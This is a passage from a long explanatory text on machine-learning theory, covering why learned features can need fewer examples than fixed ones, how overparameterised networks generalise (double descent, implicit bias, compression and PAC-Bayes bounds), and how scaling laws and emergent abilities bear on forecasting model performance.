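TabPFN-3's leads on the first two datasets are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. XGBoost's leads on the two intensive-care datasets are larger than that variation, clearly so on MIMIC and by several times on eICU. Both of these datasets come from very large hospital databases, which fits the view that trees keep their advantage on big tables, but two datasets are too few to establish it. As of late 2026, boosted trees are no longer the obvious first choice for a table of a few thousand rows, but anyone with a larger table has good reason to try both methods.

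### One network for many tasks

The work needed to move a pretrained network to a new task has shrunk steadily. In 2013 it meant training a new classifier on frozen features, and with BERT it meant adding a layer and fine-tuning. By late 2026, the leading general-purpose models take images as well as text, and a written request is usually enough. With the same weights, a model can translate a contract, explain a chart, write and test a program, or prove a theorem. Developers train these models further after pretraining so that they follow instructions, but they do it once for all these uses.

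Specialised networks are still used where the data look little like text or photographs, and some have become more general within their field. *TabPFN-3*, for example, began with single tables and now also handles forecasting over time and databases of several linked tables.

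## Why can learned features need fewer examples than fixed ones?

Learned features improved results most on photographs, sound and text, and least on tabular data. Theory explains part of this pattern. Mathematicians have proved that, for certain artificial tasks, a network that learns its features needs far fewer examples than a method with fixed features. The universal approximation theorem, the most famous theorem about neural networks, doesn't address how many examples a network needs.

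### Universal approximation

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. Take such a function f, whose inputs each lie between 0 and 1, and choose any error above zero, however small. Then some sum of the form

G(x) = a1·σ(w1·x + b1) + … + aN·σ(wN·x + bN)

differs from f(x) by less than that error at every point x. Here σ is the sigmoid, each w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, and N is the number of hidden units. Other activation functions work too. According to the survey by Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, a continuous activation function is good enough unless it is a polynomial.

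With one input, the theorem holds because a very steep sigmoid is almost a step, and a sum of steps is a staircase that can follow any curve. If f never changes by more than 5 per unit of input, 50 steps keep the error within 0.1. With more inputs, the same construction has to cover a grid, and dividing each of ten inputs into ten gives 10 billion cells. The theorem sets no limit on the number of terms, N, and Cybenko suspected that most problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms".

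The universal approximation theorem gives no reason to prefer deep networks, since it needs only one hidden layer. It gives no reason to prefer learned features either, because sums of fixed sine and cosine waves can also approximate any continuous function. It also doesn't show how to find the right weights, and a limited set of examples might not contain enough information to determine them.

Andrew Barron came closer to an explanation in 1993 by studying functions with limited rapid variation, as measured by a number B. For inputs within a distance r of the origin, about N well-chosen sigmoid units can approximate such a function with an average squared error of at most 4r²B²/N. The number of inputs does not appear in this formula, though B may grow with it. Barron also proved that with N features fixed in advance and d inputs, the worst-case squared error over these functions shrinks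 no faster than about (1/N)^(2/d). With 100 inputs, halving that error can take 2^50, or about a million billion, times as many features. Adapting features to the target can therefore greatly reduce the number of features needed, but these results do not show that it reduces the number of examples.

### What depth adds

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave a simple example of a function that favours depth. It starts from a tent shape, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. Between 0 and 1, two ReLU units compute it exactly:

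t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

At x = 0.75, for example, this gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

When the output of one tent is fed into another, the result has two peaks and four straight pieces. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, the first tent's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second tent traces its whole shape. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, the first tent's output falls back to 0, and the second tent traces its shape again. Each further tent doubles the number of peaks and pieces, so ten tents give 512 peaks and 1,024 pieces. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a tent's output always lies between 0 and 1, so it is a valid input for the next. A network can therefore repeat the same two units in each of ten hidden layers, using 20 units in total.

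A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units for the same function, because each ReLU unit adds at most one bend and 1,024 straight pieces meet at 1,023 bends. In general, feeding one function into another can multiply their numbers of pieces, whereas adding functions only adds those numbers.

A small shallow network can't approximate this function well either. Telgarsky took 1,024 evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. The deep network classifies all of them correctly, while any network with a single hidden layer of 64 ReLU units misclassifies at least a sixth of them. Mukherjee and Talukdar note that a later version of the theorem also covers boosted decision trees.

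Telgarsky acknowledges that the example is very special. Its output goes from 0 to 1 when x moves by less than a thousandth, and few useful properties of a photograph are so sensitive. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (2017) cites a result for the broader class of functions built up from simpler ones. For these, deep networks need exponentially fewer units than the best known estimates for shallow networks. This is weaker evidence than Telgarsky's proof, since someone may yet find a shallow network with fewer units. Both results concern what a network can represent, and neither establishes whether training would find that representation.

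### Two ways to train a wide network

Take a network with one hidden layer of N units, whose output is the sum of the units' outputs, each multiplied by 1/√N or −1/√N at random. At the start, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel out, and the total is of ordinary size. Training can move every unit in the direction that helps, so that the changes add up. If each unit's output changes by δ, the network's output changes by

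N · δ/√N = √N · δ.

In a network with 10,000 units, the output changes by 1 if every unit changes by only 0.01. The wider the network, the less its features change during training, which researchers call lazy training.

A lazy network is in effect a fixed-feature method. Because its weights barely change, its output stays close to

starting output + sum over all weights of (change in the weight × starting slope for that weight),

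where the slope is the rate at which the output changes with the weight. The slopes depend on the input and the starting weights, but not on anything the network has learned. They therefore act as fixed features, one per weight, and training determines only how much each one counts. The dot product of two inputs' lists of slopes is a kernel, like those of support vector machines. Arthur Jacot and colleagues named it the neural tangent kernel in 2018.

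The network with one hidden unit that we trained by hand in the first section shows how to calculate the kernel. It computed w2·ReLU(w1·x), with w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1. The slopes for w1 and w2 were 2 and 1 for the input 2, and 1 and 0.5 for the input 1, so the kernel for this pair of inputs was 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. One training step raised the weights to 0.9 and 1.2, which changed the slopes for the input 2 to 2.4 and 1.8. Because its slopes changed this much, the network was not lazy. The slopes would hardly have changed in a very wide network.

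Theorists like lazy training because they can prove so much about it. In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) explain that, under suitable conditions, the training loss falls exponentially fast to zero and the approximation above also holds on new inputs. Under those conditions, training does not get stuck in local minima, which was an old worry. But Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, point out that in the closely related theory of very wide networks with few examples, the representations do not depend on the training targets at all. Simon and colleagues note that lazy theories often predict that networks need more examples than they do.

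A designer can make the features change during training by multiplying the outputs of the N units by 1/N instead of 1/√N. Changing each unit by δ then changes the network's output by only δ, so in this "feature-learning regime" the units have to change substantially however many there are.

Networks of ordinary size can train in either way. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions used by the smaller network's units. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to lazy training. A lazy network can do well there because its starting weights come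 from pretraining instead of being random.

### One hidden direction among a thousand inputs

The clearest advantage in examples comes from a target that depends on a single direction. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is z³, where

z = w·x

is one particular weighted sum of the inputs, and the squares of its weights add up to 1. The learner sees the inputs and the targets but does not know w.

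A fixed-feature method has to allow for every direction that w might have, so it must estimate a coefficient for each of about 167 million products of three inputs, counting those that repeat an input. A network that learns features only has to find the 1,000 weights in w and then fit a curve in one variable. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) shows that, with d inputs and a polynomial of degree p, kernel methods need on the order of d^p examples, while networks that learn features need on the order of d. For this target, that is a billion examples compared with a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms.

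With fewer than a billion examples, the fixed-feature method can still learn part of the target. The best straight-line approximation to z³ is 3z, which accounts for 60 per cent of the variance, and a kernel method can learn it from a few thousand examples. The task requires so many examples because of the remaining 40 per cent.

Gradient descent can find w because, early in training, the gradient for a hidden unit's weights depends largely on the average of target × input over the examples. With unlimited data, this average points exactly along w and, for this target, has a length of about 0.8. With n examples and targets of variance 1, each of the average's d components has a random error of about 1/√n, so the total error has a length of about √(d/n). This is about 3.2 with 100 examples, which is large enough to hide the direction of w, but about 0.3 with 10,000, which leaves the direction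 clear.

This method depends on the shape of the target. If the target is z² instead, the average of target × input is zero, because z and −z give the same target, and the learner must use a subtler pattern. For some targets, the simplest patterns all vanish and the direction is much harder to find. *A Derandomization Framework for Structure Discovery* (2025) reviews measures of this difficulty and reports that networks can reduce it by reusing examples.

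The theorem also compares learned features only with features chosen without knowledge of w. A designer who knew w could supply z, z² and z³ as features and would need only a handful of examples. The theorem is therefore consistent with the success of hand-designed features on Caltech-101, because those features contained knowledge about images that a network trained from scratch would have had to learn from a few examples.

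### Data built in levels

One layer of learned features is enough to find a single direction. Photographs seem to have several levels of structure, since edges form eyes and eyes are parts of faces. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, analyse how a deep network might learn such data one level at a time. Their method, Neural LoFi, is a simplified version of gradient descent for networks that start with very small weights and train their layers in order. At each layer, the program mainly looks for weighted sums φ of the current representation that make

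average of (label × φ²)

as far from zero as possible. It keeps the best of these as features, passes them through random weights and an activation function to get a richer representation, and repeats the search there. At the end, it fits an ordinary weighted sum to the labels.

The search can find useful combinations of inputs, as exclusive-or shows. Let each input be −1 or 1, and let the label be 1 if the inputs are equal and −1 if they differ. Neither input alone helps predict the label, since the averages of label × input and label × input² are both zero. But the square of x1 + x2 is 4 when the inputs are equal and 0 when they differ, so it determines the label. The hidden units in the first section's hand-built exclusive-or network used the same sum.

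Dandi and colleagues then apply the method to an artificial task with two hidden levels. Each first-level feature combines products of two inputs, a single second-level feature combines products of two first-level features, and the label depends only on the second-level feature. As a function of the raw inputs, the second-level feature involves products of four. In their experiments, the number of first-level features was about the square root of the number of inputs. For 100 inputs and ten first-level features, the rates work out as follows, again without constants:

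| Method | Examples needed | With 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features, to beat guessing | d^4 | 100 million |
| Features learned level by level | d^2.5 | 100,000 |

In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error dropped at about the predicted number of examples, and the learned features began to match the hidden ones at the same point.

Depth matters here because learning only the first level would leave a complicated function of ten quantities to fit. A second layer of learned features reduces those ten quantities to one. This saving requires each level to produce a simple statistical pattern in the labels that the program can detect using only the levels it has already learned.

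Telgarsky's function appears to fail this condition. It applies the tent map ten times, and its output averages 1/2 over any stretch that covers a few peaks, so smooth features of the input have almost no correlation with the output. A deep network can represent the function with 20 units, but learning it from examples by gradient descent would probably be very hard.

Dandi and colleagues also tested Neural LoFi on real images by having it separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. It made fewer errors than fixed random features. With little data, it also matched or beat networks trained by gradient descent, but gradient descent did better with longer training on more data. Its first layer contained colour and edge detectors much like those in trained convolutional networks. Individual features became stable at about the number of examples the theory predicted. The theory therefore seems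 to describe the early part of training better than the rest, and it does not yet cover attention.

### Where fixed features do better

Learning features can also make predictions worse. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, identify when this happens in networks without activation functions. These networks can only compute a weighted sum of their inputs, but their representations still change during training. Bhandarkar and Hanin train a very wide network for one step of gradient descent, then compare ridge regression predictions from the new features with those from the starting features. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which shrinks predictions towards zero.

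The step strengthens whatever direction in the data correlates with the targets. This effect grows with depth and is 5 times as strong in the second layer as in the first, 14 times in the third and 30 times in the fourth. The step changes the final predictions only by multiplying them all by a constant of at least 1. This undoes some of the shrinkage, which restores real signal but also amplifies noise.

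Whether learned features beat fixed ones depends on the data. Bhandarkar and Hanin consider inputs that vary equally in every direction except one, which has extra variance. The target is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus noise. Learned features help when the extra variance is large and its direction is close enough to that of the target's weights. With a fifth as many examples as input dimensions and an extra variance of 10, learned features have a guaranteed advantage if the squared alignment between the two directions, divided by the noise variance, is between about 0.13 and 0.48. Learned features never beat well-tuned fixed ones if no direction has extra variance, or if the one that does is unrelated to the target. In some settings, fixed features have the lower error.

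Learned features need fewer examples only when the target or the inputs have some structure to exploit. In the z³ example, the inputs also varied equally in every direction, but the target had such structure, and learned features reduced the number of examples needed by almost a billion. A kernel method has to consider 167 million products to learn z³, whereas a plain weighted sum of 1,000 inputs has only 1,000 unknown weights, and the inputs themselves are already the right features. Tables may have less structure for learned features to exploit.

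*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares recurrent networks with ordinary deep ones and finds another threshold. Both form the same representations until the training signal is strong enough, at which point the recurrent network's representations become correlated from one time step to the next. On sequences, sharing weights across time steps also lets the recurrent network learn from fewer examples, much as sharing weights across positions does for images.

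### How far do the results carry over to real data?

Real data differ sharply from the data these models assume. The pixels of a photograph are not independent draws from a bell curve, and nobody knows how many hidden levels a photograph has or whether each leaves the trace that Neural LoFi requires. Real networks also have activation functions and train for far more than one step. Simon and colleagues accept much of this, writing that each solvable nonlinear model captures only part of how networks learn and that no common framework connects these models.

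They reply that physics progressed in the same way. The harmonic oscillator, an idealised weight on a spring, describes few real objects exactly, but physicists learned from it what to look for in many others. The comparison is reasonable, but physicists could check the oscillator against many real springs and pendulums. The tests of Neural LoFi on photographs are much more limited, and the main test uses only two categories.

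The objection applies more to the numbers than to the principle. The z³ target is artificial, but it is enough to prove that learned features can need far fewer examples than fixed ones. A rate such as d^2.5, however, depends on how Dandi and colleagues built their data. No one has derived a corresponding rate for photographs, so the theory can't yet be used to estimate how many more images than ImageNet's 1.2 million AlexNet would have needed with fixed features.

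## Why do networks with more weights than examples work on new data?

AlexNet had about 50 weights for every training image, yet it did well on new images. By the usual statistical reasoning, a model with that many weights per example should memorise its training data and fail on new data. A digit-reading network with more weights than examples had already puzzled LeCun and colleagues in 1995.

### The classical guarantee

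Classical learning theory limits the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new examples from the same source. A function can fit the training examples by luck, and this becomes more likely the more functions a model can choose from. If a model can compute M different functions and trains on n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ all of them satisfy

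error on new examples ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 1,000 functions, 50,000 examples and a δ of 0.05, the gap is at most one percentage point. A network with 1.65 million 32-bit weights can compute up to 2^53,000,000 functions. The square root is about 19, so the theorem guarantees only that the error is below 1,900 per cent, a bound that theorists call vacuous.

More refined versions replace M with a measure of capacity. For two categories, the standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a model can label in every possible way. A network's capacity generally grows with its number of weights, but a model with few weights can also have a large capacity. For example, the curves sin(αx) have one adjustable number, α, and an infinite VC dimension.

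Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues argue in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) that researchers misapplied this theory and so confined themselves to small models. The theory does not predict that large networks will fail. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that its guarantees must hold for every possible source of data, and that a model without such a guarantee may still do well on the data it is used on.

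### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with random ones. The images then gave no clue to their labels, so a network could only memorise them. The networks below trained without weight decay or altered copies of the images:

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
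|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (a relative of GoogLeNet) | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |

Training with the same settings took only a little longer on random labels than on true ones. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network was trained on more than a million random labels and learned 95.2 per cent of them.

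This rules out any explanation based only on how much a network can fit. The small Inception network has the same capacity whichever labels it trains on. With random labels, its error is 0 on the training images and 90 per cent on new ones, so a correct bound based on capacity must allow a gap of 90 points. The same bound applies to the true labels, and it is too loose to explain why the network works on new images. Gradient descent also reached functions that fit random labels, so the explanation cannot be that it reaches only a small, simple subset of the functions a network can compute.

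Regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, is not the main explanation either. Without dropout, weight decay or altered training images, the larger Inception network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.8 to 59.8 per cent, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing.

Kernel methods raise the same puzzle. Mikhail Belkin's *Fit without fear* (2021) describes a two-category task in which 80 per cent of the labels were random. Half of those are wrong, so the best possible classifier has an error of 40 per cent, while random guessing has an error of 50 per cent. A kernel method that fitted every training label came close to 40 per cent on new examples. A bound on the error for new examples would have to fall between 40 and 50 per cent to be both correct and informative, but the usual measures of capacity do not depend on how noisy the labels are.

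### Fitting a curve with too many coefficients

A small calculation shows how extra coefficients can make predictions better. Suppose a quantity is always 1, but two measurements give 1 at t = 0 and, because of noise, 1.2 at t = 0.1. The model is

y = a + b·t + c·sin(5πt),

and we can use the first coefficient, the first two, or all three. With three coefficients, infinitely many curves pass through both points. We choose the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest a² + b² + c².

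| Coefficients | Fitted curve | Fits both points? | Prediction at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | no | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1 + 2t | yes | 3 |
| 3 | 1 + 0.02t + 0.2·sin(5πt) | yes | 1.02 |

With two coefficients, only one line fits, and its slope must be steep to fit the noise. With a third coefficient, a small wave can fit the noise instead. The steep line still fits, but its squared coefficients add up to 5, compared with 1.04 for the new curve. The new curve still wobbles by about 0.2 around the true value.

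The error therefore rises as the number of coefficients approaches the number of points, then falls again beyond it. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model can first fit every training example. Researchers call this pattern double descent because the error usually also falls earlier, as the smallest models become more flexible.

The second descent depends on how the features are scaled. If the third feature were 0.01·sin(5πt), using it would require a coefficient 100 times as large. The smallest-norm curve would then contain very little of the wave and would predict 2.98 at t = 1.

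*Fitting very flexible models* (Hogg and Villar, 2021) shows both effects by fitting sums of waves to 23 data points. The prediction error was many times larger with about 23 coefficients than with very few or very many. With many equally weighted waves, the fitted curve passed through every point but dropped to 0 almost everywhere between them. Giving more weight to slow waves made the curve smooth. Ridge regression removed the peak in error near 23 coefficients.

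### Double descent in networks

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found the same pattern in larger models. They first took a network whose hidden units were random and fixed, and trained only its output weights on 10,000 MNIST digits. With 10,000 hidden units the model was no better than guessing, but with many more it beat the best of the small models. They then trained every weight of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. The error peaked at about 50 hidden units, or around 40,000 weights, which is one weight for each combination of training image and category.

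By that count, a network would need about a billion weights to fit ImageNet exactly, and Belkin and colleagues suggest that many ImageNet networks are still below that threshold. The count is probably too high for deep networks, since Zhang and colleagues randomly relabeled ImageNet's images and their Inception network fitted nearly all of the new labels with far fewer weights.

Label noise makes the peak larger. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports this for 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with 0, 10 and 20 per cent of the labels altered. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found a peak even without added label noise, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories.

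Double descent matters less in practice than its fame suggests. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the peak in test error is not expected with usual methods such as early stopping, which ends training before the network fits every example. The shape also depends on plotting error against the number of weights. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) shows that in linear regression, coefficients added beyond the threshold give the model better features without making the fit more flexible, so the double curve is two ordinary curves joined together.

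### Does gradient descent prefer simple solutions?

Gradient descent can find the smallest weights that fit the examples even when the loss doesn't favor small weights. For a model that computes a weighted sum, each step changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs. If the weights start at 0, they always remain such a combination. Only one combination of the inputs fits all the examples exactly, and it is the solution with the smallest norm. In the curve example, gradient descent from 0 would arrive at the three-coefficient curve in the table. Researchers call this kind of preference an implicit bias.

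This proof covers weighted sums and extends to networks in the lazy regime, where the features barely change. No equally general result exists for networks that learn their features. Even with fixed features, a small norm doesn't reliably indicate a low test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method and got a test error of 1.2 per cent, with a norm of about 220. Features from a standard image filter halved the error to 0.6 per cent but raised the norm to 390. The norm can be used to compare solutions that use the same features, but not to judge which features are good.

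Smoothness also has a drawback. In the curve example, a small wave absorbed the noise and did little harm elsewhere. But *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* found that when a training image is mislabelled, large networks also confidently predict the wrong label for inputs close to it.

Other experiments suggest that gradient descent isn't essential for generalisation. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites work in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit its training examples. These networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent. Guessing weights is feasible only for small problems, but at least for those, most of the weight settings that fit the training examples must also generalise.

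### Flat regions of the loss

The shape of the loss could explain why good solutions are so common. A solution is flat if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss. Flat regions contain more weight settings than sharp ones, so training is more likely to end up in them. One measure of flatness, effective dimensionality, adds up λ/(λ + α) over all directions, where λ is the curvature of the loss in a direction and α is a constant. If the curvatures are 100, 10 and 0.01 and α is 1, the total is 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.01 = 1.91, so the data determine about two of the three directions. Wilson reports that beyond the interpolation threshold, both effective dimensionality and test error fall as networks get wider.

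The evidence is only a correlation, and flatness depends on which weights are used to represent a function. The network from the first section, y = w2·ReLU(w1·x), had w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1. Changing the weights to 5 and 0.1 gives the same output for every input. But for the input 2, raising w2 by 0.1 now changes the output by 1 instead of 0.1, so the same function has become much sharper. Zhang and colleagues point out that in models that compute a weighted sum, the curvature is identical at every solution that fits the training examples exactly, so it can't be used to tell which solutions will work on new data.

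### Bounds that measure simplicity

Instead of counting all the functions a network could compute, a bound can measure how simple the chosen one is. Before seeing the data, we give each function h a share P(h) of a total of 1, with larger shares for simpler functions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The earlier bound is the special case in which all M functions have equal shares. If we instead give a share of roughly 2^−k to a function that takes k bits to store, then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69k. Anyone can compute this bound by training a network, compressing it and checking the file size.

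Unlike capacity bounds, this bound can distinguish a network that has memorised random labels from one trained on true labels. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten categories needs at least 166,000 bits to store them, which makes the bound about 107 per cent and so correctly guarantees nothing about new data. A network trained on true labels may compress much further. If it still fitted every training image when compressed to just under 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, the bound would be about 17 per cent.

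PAC-Bayes bounds refine this approach by applying to a range of weight settings, Q, instead of a single one. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with a measure of how far Q is from P. If the loss is flat around the trained weights, so that many nearby settings work equally well, Q can be wide, which makes this measure smaller and the bound tighter. Wilson cites a PAC-Bayes bound from 2022 that guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. Researchers have since computed non-vacuous bounds for language models with billions of weights.

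### Is any of this special to neural networks?

Wilson argues that theory from before the deep learning boom already covered how networks with more weights than examples can work on new data. His main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with each power of x. If the penalty doubles each time, a coefficient on x^10 is penalized 1,024 times as much as the same coefficient on the constant term. Such a polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve but can still fit pure noise exactly. Gaussian processes, a kind of kernel method, reproduce the results of the experiments with partly random labels, and physicists had described double descent by 1989. Wilson generally recommends a very flexible model with a preference for simple solutions. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had a precise measure by which large networks are simple, and Wilson proposes compressed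 size.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this leaves a gap in the explanation. Whether a function is simple depends on the language used to describe it, just as the smallest-norm curve depended on how we scaled the wave. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function to good generalisation without an assumption about the data. PAC-Bayes bounds are small only if functions that are simple under the chosen P fit the data, and Wilson's claim that real-world data favour such functions is an assumption of this kind.

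Despite this objection, the bound holds for any data and any P fixed in advance. A network that fits its examples and compresses well will very probably do well on new examples from the same source. But as the objection shows, the bound doesn't explain why photographs and text allow such compact solutions or why training finds them. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem biased toward more compressible solutions.

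Wilson's examples also reproduce the pattern of neural networks' results more closely than their accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a kernel method on raw CIFAR-10 pixels had an error of 46 per cent, against 14 per cent for the small Inception network. Passing the images through random convolutional filters beforehand reduced the kernel method's error to 17 per cent, so much of the difference seems to come from convolution. Wilson agrees that learning features helps distinguish neural networks, though other methods can do it too.

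### Can a bound forecast a network's test error?

By 2026, researchers have firmly established that counting weights does not show whether a model will overfit, and that a model can fit noisy examples exactly and still predict well. Mathematicians can calculate the double descent curve exactly for weighted sums, but they have no comparable account of deep networks that learn their features. Wilson notes that large language models often have fewer weights than training examples, so the original puzzle does not arise for many of them.

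No existing bound is tight enough to forecast the test error of a realistic network. The 16.6 per cent guarantee on CIFAR-10 is more than twice the 6.4 per cent error that a 110-layer residual network achieved in 2015. Computing these bounds also requires the trained weights, and once a network is trained, researchers can measure its error to within about a percentage point using 10,000 test images. Simon and colleagues describe a shift in the field from worst-case guarantees to predictions of typical behaviour that researchers can check by experiment.

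## What can be predicted about a network before it is trained?

Developers can forecast a large network's average loss before training it, provided they have already trained smaller networks of the same design. They find it much harder to forecast particular abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers.

### A formula for the loss

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability they give to each actual next token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion weights and fitted the scaling law

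L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens,

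L = 1.69 + 406.4/4,868 + 410.7/2,517 = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94.

This corresponds to a typical probability of e^−1.94, or 14 per cent, for the correct next token.

Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion weights, had been trained on 300 billion tokens, which took roughly as much compute. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, so a smaller network trained on more text should do better. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the 70-billion-weight model, which they named Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

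Chinchilla also showed that an earlier forecast was wrong. A scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the network 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. The OpenAI researchers had used the same learning-rate schedule for every training run, regardless of length, and most of their networks were small. Gundlach and colleagues add that the OpenAI team left some of the weights out of its counts.

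The 2022 formula needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and repeated the fit. The original formula recommended about 70 tokens per weight, whereas Chinchilla had used 20, in line with two other methods in the same paper. The fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed, and rounding the exponents for publication had made the errors worse. The corrected law is

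L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

which gives about 1.97 for Chinchilla and recommends about 20 tokens per weight. The total hardly changes, but the part that more weights or more text could still remove shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16.

Small errors in the exponents matter most in long extrapolations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to weights is proportional to C^((α − β)/(α + β)), where C is compute. If compute grows a thousandfold, the ratio falls by 16 per cent with the corrected exponents but rises by about 80 per cent with the unrounded original ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per weight is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model for longer because it costs less to run.

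### How far ahead can developers forecast?

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of internal code, based on runs that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Outsiders can't reproduce the forecast because the report does not disclose the model's size or training compute.

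OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve small programming problems from a test called HumanEval, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six levels of difficulty. The forecasts were good except at the easiest level, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. The method needs problems that the smaller models sometimes solve, because a pass rate of zero gives no trend to extrapolate.

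On another task, Hindsight Neglect, models must judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so the earlier trend would have given the wrong prediction.

Even forecasts of loss become less reliable the further they extrapolate. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that the Hoffmann formula matched the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but less well when fitted only to the lower-compute runs and used to predict ones with up to 50 times more compute. Their own model treats training as noisy gradient descent in a bowl with very many dimensions, some steep and some nearly flat. A larger network can move in more of these dimensions, more steps bring it closer to the bottom, and larger batches reduce the noise. Fitted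 to smaller runs, this model predicted losses well at up to 1,000 times their compute, including the effect of batch size, which the Hoffmann formula leaves out. The largest of these runs used about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly one eight-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until they reached 13 billion weights. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while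 some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

One of their examples shows how such a pattern can mislead experts. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed the test even at 175 billion weights. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training task, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later passed without that change, at 540 billion weights.

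Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a test counts a ten-word answer as correct only if every word is right. If each word is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10:

| Accuracy per word | Average wrong words in ten | Exact matches |
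|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

When per-word accuracy rises modestly, from 0.80 to 0.95, exact matches rise from 11 to 60 per cent. Small tests exaggerate the effect because a model with a true score of 0.6 per cent will more likely than not get all of 100 questions wrong and appear to lack the ability.

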